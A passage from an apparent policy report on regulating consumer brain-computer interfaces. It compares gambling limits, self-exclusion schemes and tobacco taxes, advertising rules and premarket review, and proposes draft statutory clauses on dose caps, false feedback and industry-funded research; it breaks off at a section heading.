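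The objection is weaker for a BCI, for two reasons. First, electrical current and ultrasound are not speech, so a state can limit what a stimulator does much as it limits any other hazardous product. Second, where the output is content, the draft ban still lets the maker publish and recommend anything it likes, and only bars it from using the user's neural signals to prolong use. A headphone company would struggle to show that it expresses a message when it uses those signals to pick the song a listener is least able to turn off.

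The objection is stronger in other respects. Most of the rules above protect minors, while this ban would also cover adults, who have a right to hear what they choose and may enjoy a game that adapts to their attention. The Court's decision in *Sorrell* also gives companies some basis for arguing that using data is speech. Even under the more lenient test for rules that don't depend on content, a state has to show that the harm is real, not conjectured. The states suing Meta could draw on years of internal research and the experience of millions of users, but nobody has comparable evidence about consumer BCIs.

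Legislators can improve the law's chances in court by putting the effect test first. A maker can breach the second paragraph only if it has a trial showing that its own users stayed longer and were less satisfied with how they spent the time, which is better evidence than most social media laws have had. The ban based on purpose is easier to challenge because it applies before anyone has shown harm. Drafters should therefore make the two paragraphs severable, so that a court can strike down one and keep the other.

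## Limiting speed, spending and sessions: what gambling rules have achieved

Gambling regulators limit how fast a game runs, how much a player can stake or lose, and how long a session lasts. They also have better data than social media regulators, because online gambling companies record every bet. The results of these limits are most useful for regulating BCI games and stimulators, whose makers also control the timing and strength of each reward.

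### How gambling machines keep people playing

A slot machine can complete a play in about three seconds, so someone can play over a thousand times an hour with no natural moment to stop. Autoplay starts each new spin without a button press.

Slot machine makers can also make near misses more common. Suppose a reel shows 22 positions, one of them a jackpot symbol, but the software draws from 64 numbers. It assigns one number to the jackpot and five to each of the blank spaces beside it. In 64 spins, the jackpot symbol then lands on the payline once on average and stops just above or below it ten times. In 1989 Nevada's regulators banned machines that picked a losing result and then displayed a near miss, but they still allowed reels weighted this way.

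Clark and colleagues (2009) found that people enjoyed near misses less than other losses but wanted to play more after them, which fits the distinction between wanting something and liking it. But Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2020) reviewed the research, ran their own experiments and found little evidence that near misses make people play for longer.

Some slot machines present losses as wins. A player who stakes £1 across 20 lines and gets 30p back has lost 70p, but the machine lights up and plays sounds as it would for a win. Dixon and colleagues (2010) measured sweating in novice players and found that they responded to these losses much as they did to real wins.

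Since October 2021, Britain has required online slots to take at least 2.5 seconds a spin, and has banned autoplay and any celebration of a payout no larger than the stake. The regulator, the Gambling Commission, cautiously concludes in its *Assessment of online games design changes* that play became less intense. The changes took effect together, so it is hard to say which of them mattered.

### Loss per hour

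A player's expected loss per hour is the stake, times the number of plays per hour, times the house edge (the share of each stake that the operator keeps on average). Britain's fixed-odds betting terminals, which offered roulette in betting shops, let people stake £100 every 20 seconds, while the next most popular machines had a £2 limit, according to LSHTM's *Betting machine stakes cut to £2*. Single-zero roulette has a house edge of 2.7% because the wheel has 37 numbers but bets pay as if it had 36. At 180 plays an hour, the expected loss at the maximum stake was therefore £100 × 180 × 0.027, or £486 an hour. In April 2019 the government cut the maximum stake to £2, which reduced the expected loss to £9.72 an hour.

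Someone who bet £100 on red 180 times in an hour would finish ahead about a third of the time, so the result of an hour's play is a poor guide to what the game costs on average.

The table applies the same formula to other limits, assuming a 5% house edge for slots. The stake limits come from *Limit-setting in online gambling* (Marionneau, Luoma and colleagues, 2025), a review of the rules in 30 European countries.

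| Product | Highest stake | Fastest play | Expected loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| British terminal roulette before the cut | £100 | 20 seconds | £486 |
| British terminal roulette after the cut | £2 | 20 seconds | £9.72 |
| British online slots, age 25 and over | £5 | 2.5 seconds | £360 |
| British online slots, age 18 to 24 | £2 | 2.5 seconds | £144 |
| German online slots | €1 | 5 seconds | €36 |
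| Norwegian online slots | NOK 30 | 3 seconds | NOK 1,800 (about €153) |

In Norway, the maximum stake in kroner is ten times the length of a play in seconds, up to NOK 100. For plays of ten seconds or less, a company that speeds up its game has to lower the maximum stake, so it cannot increase the maximum loss per hour.

### What Britain's stake limits did

In 2016 Britain had 34,000 betting terminals, on which people spent £1.82 billion a year. The University of Birmingham, whose researchers contributed to the evidence for the cut in the maximum stake, reports that the cut reduced the terminals' takings by 45%. An earlier, softer rule had required anyone who wanted to stake more than £50 to use a loyalty card or pay over the counter from April 2015. GambleAware's *FOBT £50 regulation analysis* found that this rule had not necessarily reduced harm.

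The fall in takings overstates the benefit if people lost the money elsewhere. Before the cut, the government forecast that £1.3 billion of the £1.8 billion lost on terminals each year would move to other gambling, according to The Independent. That would leave a net reduction of about £0.5 billion.

Betting-shop machines can now cost players more than £10 an hour, because they also offer slot games with a £2 stake and much faster play than roulette. The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) puts the average loss in a machine session at £12.48 over 132 spins, or about 9.5p a spin. A £2 roulette spin costs the player 5.4p on average, so much of the money must come from games with a higher house edge.

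Britain introduced the online slots limits in April and May 2025. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, takings rose 12% to £773 million, spins rose 7% and active accounts rose 6%. The average loss per session fell from £4.01 to £3.82, and the share of sessions longer than an hour fell from 5.9% to 4.4%. But some companies had changed how they measured sessions. The average loss per spin, calculated by dividing takings by spins, is unaffected by that change and rose slightly, from about 2.9p to 3.1p.

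With a 5% house edge, an average loss of 3.1p per spin means an average stake of about 60p, so a £5 limit affects few spins. The limit may still have prevented some ruinous losses that would not show up in an average. The Gambling Commission expects the first findings from an official evaluation by the end of 2026.

### Who supplies the revenue

Companies have little reason to adopt strict limits voluntarily, because much of their income comes from a small group of customers. *Concentration of gambling spending by product type* (Rossow, Kesaite and colleagues, 2024) analysed the accounts of 39,995 randomly chosen customers of Norsk Tipping, Norway's state gambling company. The top 1% accounted for 17.9% of losses, the top 5% for 39.5% and the top 10% for 52.2%.

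Some people who lose a lot can afford it, so the share of revenue from the biggest losers is not the share from people with gambling problems. Australia's Productivity Commission estimated in 2010 that problem gamblers supplied about 40% of spending on gaming machines, with a plausible range of 22% to 60%. In Norway, software used by the horse-betting operator Norsk Rikstoto classed fewer than 1% of active customers as high-risk in any month of 2025, yet those customers supplied more than 15% of revenue in five of the twelve months, according to *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2026), a report by the country's gambling regulator, Lotteritilsynet.

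### Norway's ban and its loss limits

Norway removed all its privately run slot machines in mid-2007. From 2009 it introduced about a fifth as many state-run terminals, called Multix, which require a personal card and enforce a loss limit. *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) combined twice-yearly phone surveys of 28,251 people. The share who had played on machines in the past year fell from 18.7% in 2005–2007 to 1.5% in 2008–2013. Gambling on foreign websites rose only from 3.6% to 4.2%, and gambling of any kind fell from 82.1% to 76.3%. Few of the people contacted took part, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop in machine gambling.

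Since 2016, Norsk Tipping's customers have had to set a monthly loss limit of no more than NOK 20,000 (about €1,700) across all its games. Riskier games have lower caps. In the accounts that Rossow and colleagues studied, the most anyone lost on Multix in 2019 was NOK 32,400, exactly twelve times that game's monthly limit of NOK 2,700. The most anyone lost across all games was NOK 240,612, just over twelve times the general limit. The general limit therefore stops catastrophic losses, but it allows a person to lose about 135 times as much in a year as the median customer did.

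Norsk Tipping has since lowered the cap to NOK 3,000 a month for customers aged 20 and 21 and NOK 5,000 for those aged 22 to 24 (Norsk Tipping, 2025). Sweden's state-owned gambling company estimates that a similar cap for its customers aged 18 and 19 cut the share with potentially harmful gambling from 9% to 3%.

National surveys show mixed results since the 2016 limit. The share of Norwegian adults at moderate risk rose from 2.3% in 2015 to 3.1% in 2019, according to the University of Bergen. By 2022 it was back to 2.3%, and the share with gambling problems had fallen from 1.4% to 0.6%. The limit's effect is hard to isolate because other rules changed over the same period and people's habits changed during the pandemic.

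Winnings created a loophole in loss limits. Norsk Rikstoto lets customers add the past year's winnings to their limit, and Lotteritilsynet reports that 97% of high-risk customers have turned this option on. Norsk Tipping closed a similar loophole for large prizes by paying any prize of NOK 20,000 or more directly into the customer's bank account.

Few people seem to go to another company when they reach the limit, judging by a survey of 2,352 Norsk Tipping customers in *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data*. But those who do may be most at risk. Lotteritilsynet estimates that foreign companies take about 13% of Norwegian gambling revenue, but of 422 first-time helpline conversations about online casinos in 2025, 65% concerned only foreign companies and 4% only Norsk Tipping.

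### Voluntary and mandatory limits

The share of gamblers who set voluntary limits has ranged from about 1% to 90% across studies, according to Marionneau and colleagues. Many keep gambling after they reach their limit, often by raising or deleting it. A Canadian study found that people who could not exceed the limits they set cut their spending more than people who could. Eleven of 30 European countries have some mandatory limit, but only Germany applies a single limit across competing companies, normally €1,000 a month in deposits.

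Requiring people to choose a limit is weaker than capping it, because those most at risk choose high ones. *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior* (Tørdal, Leino and Pallesen, 2025) followed 104,413 Norsk Rikstoto customers. Among those whose limit in 2021 was NOK 5,000 or less, 2.0% reached moderate or high risk in 2023, compared with 46.0% of those with limits between NOK 12,001 and 20,000. A high limit is a useful warning sign, although some of this association arises because the risk score partly depends on changes to the limit.

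Personal contact can help too. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* describes a randomised trial in which Norsk Tipping phoned some of its high-spending customers, sent letters to others and did not contact a third group. Over 12 months, expected losses fell by 30% in the phone group, 13% in the letter group and 7% in the control group.

Affordability checks base the decision to intervene on a customer's finances. Britain's government proposed detailed checks on anyone who loses £1,000 in a day or £2,000 in 90 days, according to *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*. The Netherlands planned checks on deposits above €700 a month and a ban on depositing more than 30% of income. Britain has started with lighter checks of public records for signs of financial trouble such as bankruptcy, but has not yet published results.

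### Self-exclusion

GAMSTOP is a free scheme that lets people bar themselves from every licensed gambling website in the UK for six months, one year or five years. They cannot cancel early. In July 2026, 614,738 people were using it, according to Gamstop (2026).

In 2024, Ipsos surveyed users of the self-exclusion scheme Gamstop. Gamstop reports that 75% of respondents no longer gambled online and almost half no longer gambled at all, though more than a quarter said gambling still badly affected their finances or mental health. Of the 175,000 people sent the survey, 4,651 (under 3%) replied, and those who had managed to stop may have been more likely to do so. The survey also had no comparison group, and anyone who signs up to Gamstop already wants to stop.

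People get round these schemes mainly through unlicensed websites. About 8% of GAMSTOP users have bet with unlicensed companies, some of which advertise as "non-Gamstop" casinos, according to SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market* (2025). In Sweden, *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* found that 38% of people who had joined the national register had gambled anyway. Software that blocks gambling sites on a person's phone or computer can prevent some of this gambling. GamCare's *TalkBanStop Evaluation Report* (2026) concludes that a programme combining such software with GAMSTOP and counselling works, but GamCare helps run the programme and the evidence relies heavily on what users say.

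Small design details have large effects. In November 2025, Norsk Tipping made its pause and exclusion buttons easier to find after Lotteritilsynet complained about them. Exclusions from all games rose by 200%, and exclusions from its online casino rose by 350%. Lotteritilsynet also fined the company NOK 36 million for an earlier fault that, for four months, prevented iPhone and iPad users from excluding themselves through the app.

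### Dose caps and pauses for BCIs

A BCI has no stake, but a stimulator's dose has a similar structure to a gambler's loss. For a device that passes a steady current through the scalp, the electric charge delivered is the current times the duration. A current of 2 milliamps for 20 minutes delivers 2.4 coulombs. Bikson and colleagues (2016) reviewed more than 33,000 sessions of up to 7.2 coulombs and found no reports of serious harm. A law that capped only the current at 2 milliamps would let someone use the device for eight hours and receive 57.6 coulombs. Drafters should therefore follow Norway's approach and limit strength and time together:

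> A stimulator shall limit its output, the length of each session, and the total dose in any 24 hours and any seven days. These limits shall apply to all apps combined, and no app shall be able to override them.

The regulator would need separate limits for electrical, magnetic and ultrasound devices. Charge is a much less exact measure of harm than money is in gambling, because the effect depends on where the current goes and on the person. A device that can reach the reward circuits needs a limit based on evidence about behaviour as well as tissue damage. People can build a simple electrical stimulator at home, so a cap far below the safe level might push some of them towards devices with no limits.

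Compulsory time limits make much less sense for other BCIs. Losing less money is almost always better for a gambler, but wearing a sleep headband for fewer hours may defeat its purpose. Norway requires a 15-minute break after an hour of online casino play. The same rule would wake a sleeper several times a night and repeatedly disconnect someone who uses a wristband to control their smart glasses. For games and content feeds, the law could instead require apps to have each user choose a daily limit, or "no limit", during set-up. Reductions to the limit should take effect immediately and increases after 24 hours, as the European Commission recommends for gambling.

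Spending limits would suit a BCI game that sells virtual items or random prizes, since players can lose money much as gamblers do. Affordability checks would rarely be worth the intrusion, because they would also reveal a person's finances to a company that already holds their neural data.

### Self-exclusion, near misses and a levy for BCIs

Self-exclusion transfers better, because the headset itself can enforce it:

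> The user shall be able to block games, automatically selected content or stimulation on the device for a chosen period of up to five years. The block shall cover every app, take effect immediately and last until the period ends. The control shall be visible wherever the user can start any of these functions.

The block should apply to a type of function, because someone may want to stop playing a game but still need the headset to control a computer. An exception should let a doctor restore stimulation that a patient needs. The block also has to stay in place when the software changes. The headset should therefore refuse unofficial firmware until the block expires, or an owner who can modify the device could remove the block in a weak moment. Keeping the block on the device avoids a national list of people who struggle with BCIs, but someone could still buy a second headset.

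A ban on near misses needs more care in a brain-training game than in a slot machine. A slot machine's near miss tells the player nothing about the next spin, whereas a player learning to control a brain signal may benefit from knowing that an attempt was close. The rule should therefore target false feedback:

> The maker shall not alter a result to make it appear close to success, or present a change smaller than the measurement error as an improvement.

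The second part is equivalent to Britain's ban on celebrating losses. If a focus score can vary by six points when nothing has changed, an app should not display fireworks because the score rose from 71 to 74. An auditor can check the first part by comparing the number of scores just below and just above a target. Suppose players need 75 to pass. If the scores are unaltered, 1,000 sessions should produce roughly as many scores of 73 and 74 as of 75 and 76. If there are 180 just below the target and 40 just above, the maker has probably adjusted them.

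Britain also makes gambling companies pay for research, prevention and treatment. A compulsory levy replaced voluntary donations in April 2025, so researchers no longer depend on the industry's goodwill. Companies pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of their takings, depending on the type of gambling. The government wants the levy to raise £100 million a year, according to SBC News' *GAMSTOP scores 75% success rate amid changing UK landscape* (2025). It is too recent to have a measurable effect on harm.

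The consumer BCI market is much smaller. A 1% levy on 100,000 headsets sold at $499 would raise about $500,000. That could fund a few trials testing whether people regret the time they spend on these products, but it is far too little for a treatment service. Research is also the better use of the money because nobody yet knows how many users would need treatment. An independent body should choose the studies, and makers should have to give researchers usage data from people who agree to take part.

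## Controlling sale, marketing and price: what tobacco rules have achieved

Gambling rules mostly limit what happens while someone plays, whereas tobacco rules apply earlier and affect whether a product reaches the shops, how companies advertise it, who may buy it and what it costs. Researchers have measured the effects of many of these tobacco rules.

The comparison with BCIs is limited because cigarettes kill a large share of long-term smokers and offer almost no benefit beyond relieving the craving they cause. Nearly any rule that cuts smoking therefore improves health, but a BCI may help its owner, so a rule that merely cut its use could do harm. Smokers also depend on a chemical, and a cigarette doesn't change after purchase, whereas a BCI maker can rewrite the product's software at any time.

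### What the companies knew

In January 1954, American cigarette companies took out advertisements in more than 400 newspapers promising to fund research into smoking and health. For the next four decades they denied that nicotine was addictive and that anyone had proved smoking caused cancer. Privately, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote in 1963 that the company sold nicotine, "an addictive drug".

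The companies designed cigarettes accordingly, adding ammonia compounds that convert more of the nicotine to a form the body can absorb faster. Scientists still dispute how much difference this made to smokers. Brown & Williamson developed a tobacco strain with about twice the usual nicotine. At Philip Morris in the early 1980s, the psychologist Victor DeNoble found that rats would press a lever for nicotine. The company made him withdraw a paper a journal had accepted, and closed his laboratory in 1984. He described the work to Congress in 1994.

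Smokers had sued tobacco companies since the 1950s and almost never won, partly because juries blamed them for smoking. From 1994, states sued to recover what they had spent on treating smokers. This weakened the companies' usual defence, that smokers had chosen to smoke, because the states were claiming for their own costs. Minnesota's lawyers fought hardest for internal documents and obtained tens of millions of pages. In the Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998, the four largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. They also agreed to stop advertising on billboards and with cartoon characters, close their joint research council, and put the documents online.

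The public therefore waited more than 40 years to learn what the companies knew, and learned it only because governments could afford to sue. A BCI maker could hold much better evidence than Philip Morris, where DeNoble needed a laboratory to find out what kept rats pressing a lever. A headset company can compare two versions of its app on thousands of customers and record how their brains respond.

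US tobacco law now makes companies hand over such evidence. Anyone who applies to sell a new product has to submit full reports of all health-risk investigations that they know of or reasonably should know of, according to the FDA's *Section 910 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*. A BCI law could extend this duty to products already on sale:

> The maker shall give the regulator all research that it holds, or should reasonably know of, on how its products affect users' health, mood or ability to stop using them. This includes unpublished and abandoned studies and experiments on customers. No contract shall prevent an employee or researcher from reporting such work to the regulator.

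A company could respond by avoiding research that might embarrass it, so the duty will only work if companies are also required to carry out certain studies.

### "Light" cigarettes

From 1967 the Federal Trade Commission had cigarettes tested on a machine that took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute. Companies made tiny holes in the filters that let in air and diluted the smoke, so the machine recorded less tar and nicotine. To get their usual dose of nicotine, smokers took bigger and more frequent puffs, and many covered the holes with their fingers or lips without noticing.

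A stricter Canadian test method uses 55-millilitre puffs every 30 seconds with the filter's ventilation holes blocked. The machine therefore draws 110 millilitres a minute instead of the standard 35, with no air from the holes to dilute the smoke. A 2001 review by the US National Cancer Institute found no convincing evidence that changes in cigarette design had substantially reduced disease. Some smokers had switched to light cigarettes when they might otherwise have quit. Congress banned the words "light", "mild" and "low" starting in 2010, and Philip Morris renamed Marlboro Lights as Marlboro Gold.

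A stimulator could pass a laboratory test in the same way if the test assumed one session and its users ran three, which is another reason to cap the total daily dose. Unlike a cigarette, a stimulator could also contain software that detects the test and changes the dose. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cut emissions only when they detected test conditions. Regulators should therefore use device records to compare the certified dose with the dose that ordinary owners receive, and act on any difference.

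### Taxes

Economists measure the effect of a tax using the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity people buy for each 1% change in price. In high-income countries, a 10% price rise cuts tobacco consumption by about 4% (an elasticity of −0.4), according to Tobacco Tactics' *Price and Tax*. In poorer countries, the fall is at least 5%. Guindon, Finot Cornejo and colleagues (2025) pooled existing studies and found a stronger overall elasticity of −0.75, with a wide confidence interval from −0.36 to −1.14. The elasticity was −0.54 for how much tobacco people used and only −0.14 for whether they used it at all.

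Suppose a country sells 100 million packs a year at $8 each, of which $3 is tax. The government raises the tax by 80 cents and shops pass on all of it, which raises the price by 10%. With a price elasticity of −0.4, sales fall to 96 million packs and tax revenue rises from $300 million to about $365 million. With −0.75, sales fall to 92.5 million packs and revenue still rises, to about $352 million.

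Revenue would fall only if the elasticity were stronger than about −2.1. But if tax already made up $6 of the $8, the threshold would be about −1.2, so the exact elasticity matters in a heavily taxed market. *Reducing tobacco supplier profits and pricing power* models a price cap and tax increase in England. With the stronger elasticities implied by the tax authority's estimates, smoking falls much further in the model, but the government loses at least £1.1 billion in revenue over five years.

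It is less certain who responds most to price. Some of the earlier reviews covered in *The relationship between the price and demand of alcohol, tobacco, unhealthy food* (Burton, Sharpe and colleagues, 2024) suggest that young people react more strongly to tobacco prices than adults, but Guindon and colleagues found no consistent difference by age. There is also little research on heavy consumers, as Movendi International's *Umbrella review shows raising alcohol price decreases demand and increases tax revenue* points out. Companies can also weaken the effect of a tax, for example by holding down the price of their cheapest brands so that smokers switch to those instead of quitting.

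### Advertising, packaging and smoke-free places

Partial advertising bans have mostly shifted advertising to other media. After a ban took cigarette commercials off American television and radio in January 1971, companies spent more on magazines, billboards and sponsorship. Broadcasters also no longer had to give free airtime to anti-smoking messages, and cigarette consumption per adult, which had been falling, rose for a few years. Saffer and Chaloupka (2000) compared 22 rich countries and found that comprehensive bans cut consumption by about 6%, while limited bans had little or no effect.

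Australia required plain packs from December 2012 and enlarged the health warnings at the same time. The government's review estimated that the two changes together cut the smoking rate by 0.55 percentage points over nearly three years, about a quarter of the total decline. In the US, Congress ordered graphic warnings in 2009, but packs still don't carry them. Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule* reports that in August 2026 an appeals court upheld the latest delay, because the FDA had probably exceeded its power to adjust the warnings when it added two new ones. Drafters who want warnings on a BCI should put the text in the statute or clearly authorise the regulator to write it.

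Smoke-free laws mainly protect the people around smokers. After Scotland banned smoking in enclosed public places in 2006, Pell and colleagues (2008) found that admissions for heart attacks and unstable angina at nine hospitals fell by 17%, compared with 4% in England, which had no ban yet. The effect on smokers themselves seems smaller. *A systematic review and network meta analysis of population level interventions* (Akter, 2023) cites an earlier review that found a modest increase in quitting.

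### Age 21 and Britain's ban by date of birth

In 2005 the town of Needham, Massachusetts, raised its minimum age for buying tobacco to 21. Between 2006 and 2010, the share of its high school students who had smoked in the past month fell from 13% to 7%, while in 16 nearby communities it fell from 15% to 12%. The higher age may have helped because students often get cigarettes from older friends, and few 21-year-olds are still in high school. Evidence from one town is limited. Congress raised the national minimum age to 21 in December 2019.

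Britain has gone further with the Tobacco and Vapes Act, which became law in April 2026 (Partridge, 2026, *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*). From 1 January 2027, it will be an offence anywhere in the UK for shops to sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, or for adults to buy it for them. Retailers will only have to check a date of birth against one fixed date (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026, *Selling tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers*). The oldest people the ban covers turn 18 on the day it starts, so nobody loses an existing right to buy cigarettes.

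The ban on sales by date of birth doesn't cover vapes. *Under-18 sales ban extended to nicotine products and all vapes* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026) describes an ordinary age limit for them. There is no evidence yet on whether a date-of-birth ban works. New Zealand passed one in 2022 but repealed it before it took effect.

### Which of these rules fit a BCI

| Tobacco rule | Devices that only record | Stimulators |
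|---|---|---|
| Tax | Poor fit: the owner pays once, and another hour of use costs nothing | Poor fit, unless users pay per session |
| Advertising ban | Poor fit: it would hide useful products and protect established makers | Ban advertising to minors, and consider a full ban for devices that reach the reward circuits |
| Plain packaging | Poor fit: the owner sees the box once and the app every day | Same |
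| Bans in particular places | Useful where someone else has power over the wearer, as at work or school | Same, and while driving |
| Minimum age | Weaker case, mainly about data and engagement-driven design | Good fit while the effects on developing brains are unknown |
| Ban by date of birth | No case | No case |

Taxation is the most effective of these measures for tobacco, but it would be among the least useful for consumer brain-computer interfaces. It works on cigarettes because smokers pay the tax again with every pack. A 10% tax on a $499 headset would deter some buyers, including people the headset would have helped, and wouldn't affect how long the others used it.

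Advertising rules for BCIs should concentrate on what makers claim. A law could require evidence for any claim about accuracy, mood or mental performance before an advertisement appears. It could also restrict free distribution and substantial discounts for stimulators that might create a habit, as Britain has done for tobacco since October 2026, though these restrictions would be pointless for a sleep headband.

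### The premarket test for new tobacco products

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the FDA authority over tobacco. Myers (2018) explains in *FDA Decision to Leave Thousands of Tobacco Products on Market without Review* that the agency's review of new products was meant to end the industry's long history of making tobacco products more appealing and addictive. Section 910 defines a new product as one that was not on the US market on 15 February 2007, or that a company has since modified in any way, including its design, ingredients or nicotine delivery.

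A company can avoid the full test by showing that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one sold on that date or qualifies for an exemption. Otherwise it must submit its health studies, a full list of ingredients and components, its manufacturing methods, samples and proposed labels. The FDA has 180 days to decide.

The FDA must refuse if the company has not shown that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". It has to consider the population as a whole, including people who don't use tobacco, and to take into account whether:

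- existing users become more or less likely to stop
- people who don't use tobacco become more or less likely to start

The company has the burden of proof. Where appropriate, the evidence should come from well-controlled studies, though the FDA can accept other valid scientific evidence. After authorising a product, the FDA can demand records and reports, and it must withdraw authorisation if the product no longer meets the standard.

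*What is appropriate for the protection of the public health* (2020) argues that the standard concerns only the net effect on the population's health. On this reading, harm to young people gets no extra weight, and costs or illicit trade matter only through their effects on health.

The statute gives no formula, but invented figures show how the weighing works. Suppose a new vape leads 20,000 smokers to switch completely, and each gains five years of healthy life. It also attracts 60,000 teenagers who would otherwise have used no nicotine, and each loses one year. The gain of 100,000 years exceeds the loss of 60,000, so the product passes. Now suppose that 15% of those teenagers go on to smoke and lose ten years each instead of one. The total loss rises to 141,000 years, and the product fails. The result depends on a forecast of what teenagers will do years later, which is hard to make before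 the product goes on sale.

### How e-cigarettes spread before the test applied

*Regulation of E-Cigarettes in the United States* (Gottlieb, 2019) traces how the FDA lost control of the e-cigarette market. In 2008, when few Americans vaped, the agency began blocking imports of e-cigarettes as unapproved drug-delivery devices. Two distributors sued, and the courts held that the FDA had to regulate e-cigarettes as tobacco products unless their makers claimed a therapeutic use. But the 2009 Act initially covered only cigarettes, roll-your-own and smokeless tobacco, so the FDA needed a rule extending it to e-cigarettes before it could regulate them that way.

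The FDA proposed that rule in 2014, and it took effect in August 2016. Global sales had already grown about tenfold between 2008 and 2011. With thousands of products in shops, the FDA let existing ones stay on sale for three years while companies prepared applications. In 2017 it extended this period to six years.

Juul entered the market in 2015. Its nicotine salts produced a vapour that people found easier to inhale, and its device looked like a USB drive. By the end of 2018 it had about 75% of the US market. The share of high school students who had vaped in the past month rose from 11.7% in 2017 to 27.5% in 2019, according to *Consumption of JUUL vs. Other E-Cigarette Brands among U.S. E-Cigarette Users*. Of those who vaped in 2019, 59.1% named Juul as their usual brand. The FDA did not authorise Juul's products until 2025, ten years after their launch.

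Youth vaping has since fallen sharply. The FDA's *Results from the Annual National Youth Tobacco Survey (NYTS)* puts it at 7.1% of high school students in 2025, though changes in the survey method make comparisons with 2019 inexact. The test itself can't explain much of the fall, because the most popular brand among young users was Geek Bar, which the FDA had not authorised. KSL's *Teen smoking and other tobacco use drop to lowest level* reports that officials credited price rises, education campaigns, age limits and tougher enforcement.

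There is also a serious case against the law. Cochrane reviews of randomised trials have found that nicotine e-cigarettes help more people quit smoking than patches or gum do. But cigarettes sold before February 2007 never had to pass the test, so the law made it hard to introduce a less harmful product while leaving the deadliest one on sale. *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes a lawsuit in which two subsidiaries of the cigarette company Altria accuse the agency of failing to meet its obligations, including the 180-day deadline.

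### What the test looks like in 2026

By January 2025 the FDA had authorised 34 e-cigarettes, 30 tobacco-flavoured and four menthol, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation*. That year the Supreme Court largely upheld the FDA's refusals to authorise sweet-flavoured products. But in August 2026 an appeals court held that the repeated refusals amounted to a rule, which the FDA should have opened to public comment first (Law360, *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*).

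The FDA's first authorisation of fruit-flavoured vapes, in May 2026, is the most instructive case for BCIs. Glas's vapes work only after the user proves their age with government identification and pairs the device with a phone. The FDA (2026) says that the phone app also makes random biometric checks and that the device stops working when separated from the phone. ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026) reports that, in a three-month study, the fruit flavours did not help smokers switch significantly more than a tobacco flavour did. The FDA reasoned that Glas did not have to show an added benefit for adults because the lock would prevent young people from using the vapes.

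The lock may well work, but the authorisation now depends on software. If someone defeats the lock, or an update weakens it, the reason for authorising the product no longer holds. In a BCI, software could change nearly everything that affects safety. Section 910 treats any modification as a new product, which would be unworkable for a headset that needs frequent security fixes. Exempting all updates would be worse, since a maker could get a cautious design approved and replace it a month later.

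The FDA has also retreated from enforcing the test. In *Enforcement Priorities for Certain New Tobacco Products Marketed Without Premarket Authorization* (2026), the agency acknowledges that such products are illegal but says it generally won't prioritise action against vapes and nicotine pouches whose applications it has accepted for review but not yet decided. It says it lacks the resources to pursue every unauthorised product. Paediatricians, health groups and parents have sued to overturn the policy, according to Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*. In September the FDA (2026) announced that it might replace the premarket rule, citing the illicit market and the pace of new products.

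A premarket test therefore has to start before the market grows, and the regulator needs enough staff to meet its own deadlines. The market for home ultrasound devices that reach the brain's reward circuits is at about the stage e-cigarettes had reached in 2008, or earlier. Requiring authorisation now would take nothing away from existing customers. Extending the requirement to every EEG headband would probably recreate the FDA's backlog for products with much less potential for harm.

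A BCI test would also need to weigh users against non-users differently. Tobacco law mainly counts a product as beneficial if it helps people switch from a more harmful tobacco product. A BCI test should count the device's direct benefits to its user, such as better sleep or control of a computer, and weigh them against the number of people who develop a habit they don't want.

### Keeping makers' money out of policy and research

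Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Under guidelines adopted in 2008, officials should meet companies only when strictly necessary, hold those meetings in public where possible, refuse partnerships and voluntary codes, and avoid conflicts of interest. The US has signed the treaty but never ratified it. *Whose voice counts*, a 2026 paper on commercial influence over public consultations, cites the slow US regulation of e-cigarettes as an example of industry delay through threats of litigation and prolonged administrative procedure.

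The most important lesson from tobacco for BCIs concerns research funding. Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The association doesn't prove that money changed anyone's mind, because companies may have chosen scientists who already agreed with them, but either practice would mislead a regulator who relied on the reviews.

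The treaty's guidelines rest on a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the tobacco industry and public health. BCI makers have no such conflict in general, and regulators need their engineers' help to write technical standards. Many trials couldn't happen without a maker's devices either. A BCI law should therefore let makers supply money, equipment and evidence while denying them control over results and decisions:

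> A maker that funds a study of how its products affect users shall ensure that the researchers register the study in advance, have access to all relevant data, and may publish without the maker's consent.

> The regulator must publish a record of its meetings with makers and their representatives. A person who has received money from a maker in the past three years may give evidence to a panel that sets limits on dose or design, but must not vote on the panel's decisions.

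Because the field is so small, the second clause could exclude many of the people who know most about stimulation. Those experts could still explain the evidence to the panel, and researchers from neighbouring fields such as addiction medicine and sleep science could vote. A research levy like the one on British gambling companies would gradually increase the number of experts who have never needed funding from a maker.

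## Testing products before sale and monitoring them afterwards

The FDA can judge a new tobacco product against decades of research on nicotine's effects on people. Nobody has comparable research on consumer BCIs, and no regulator has an agreed test for compulsive use or slow changes in mood. A premarket rule would achieve little without such a test, and even with one, some harms would appear only after thousands of people had used a product for years.

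### The Mental Impact Assessment and the moratorium

Bublitz and colleagues make three proposals:

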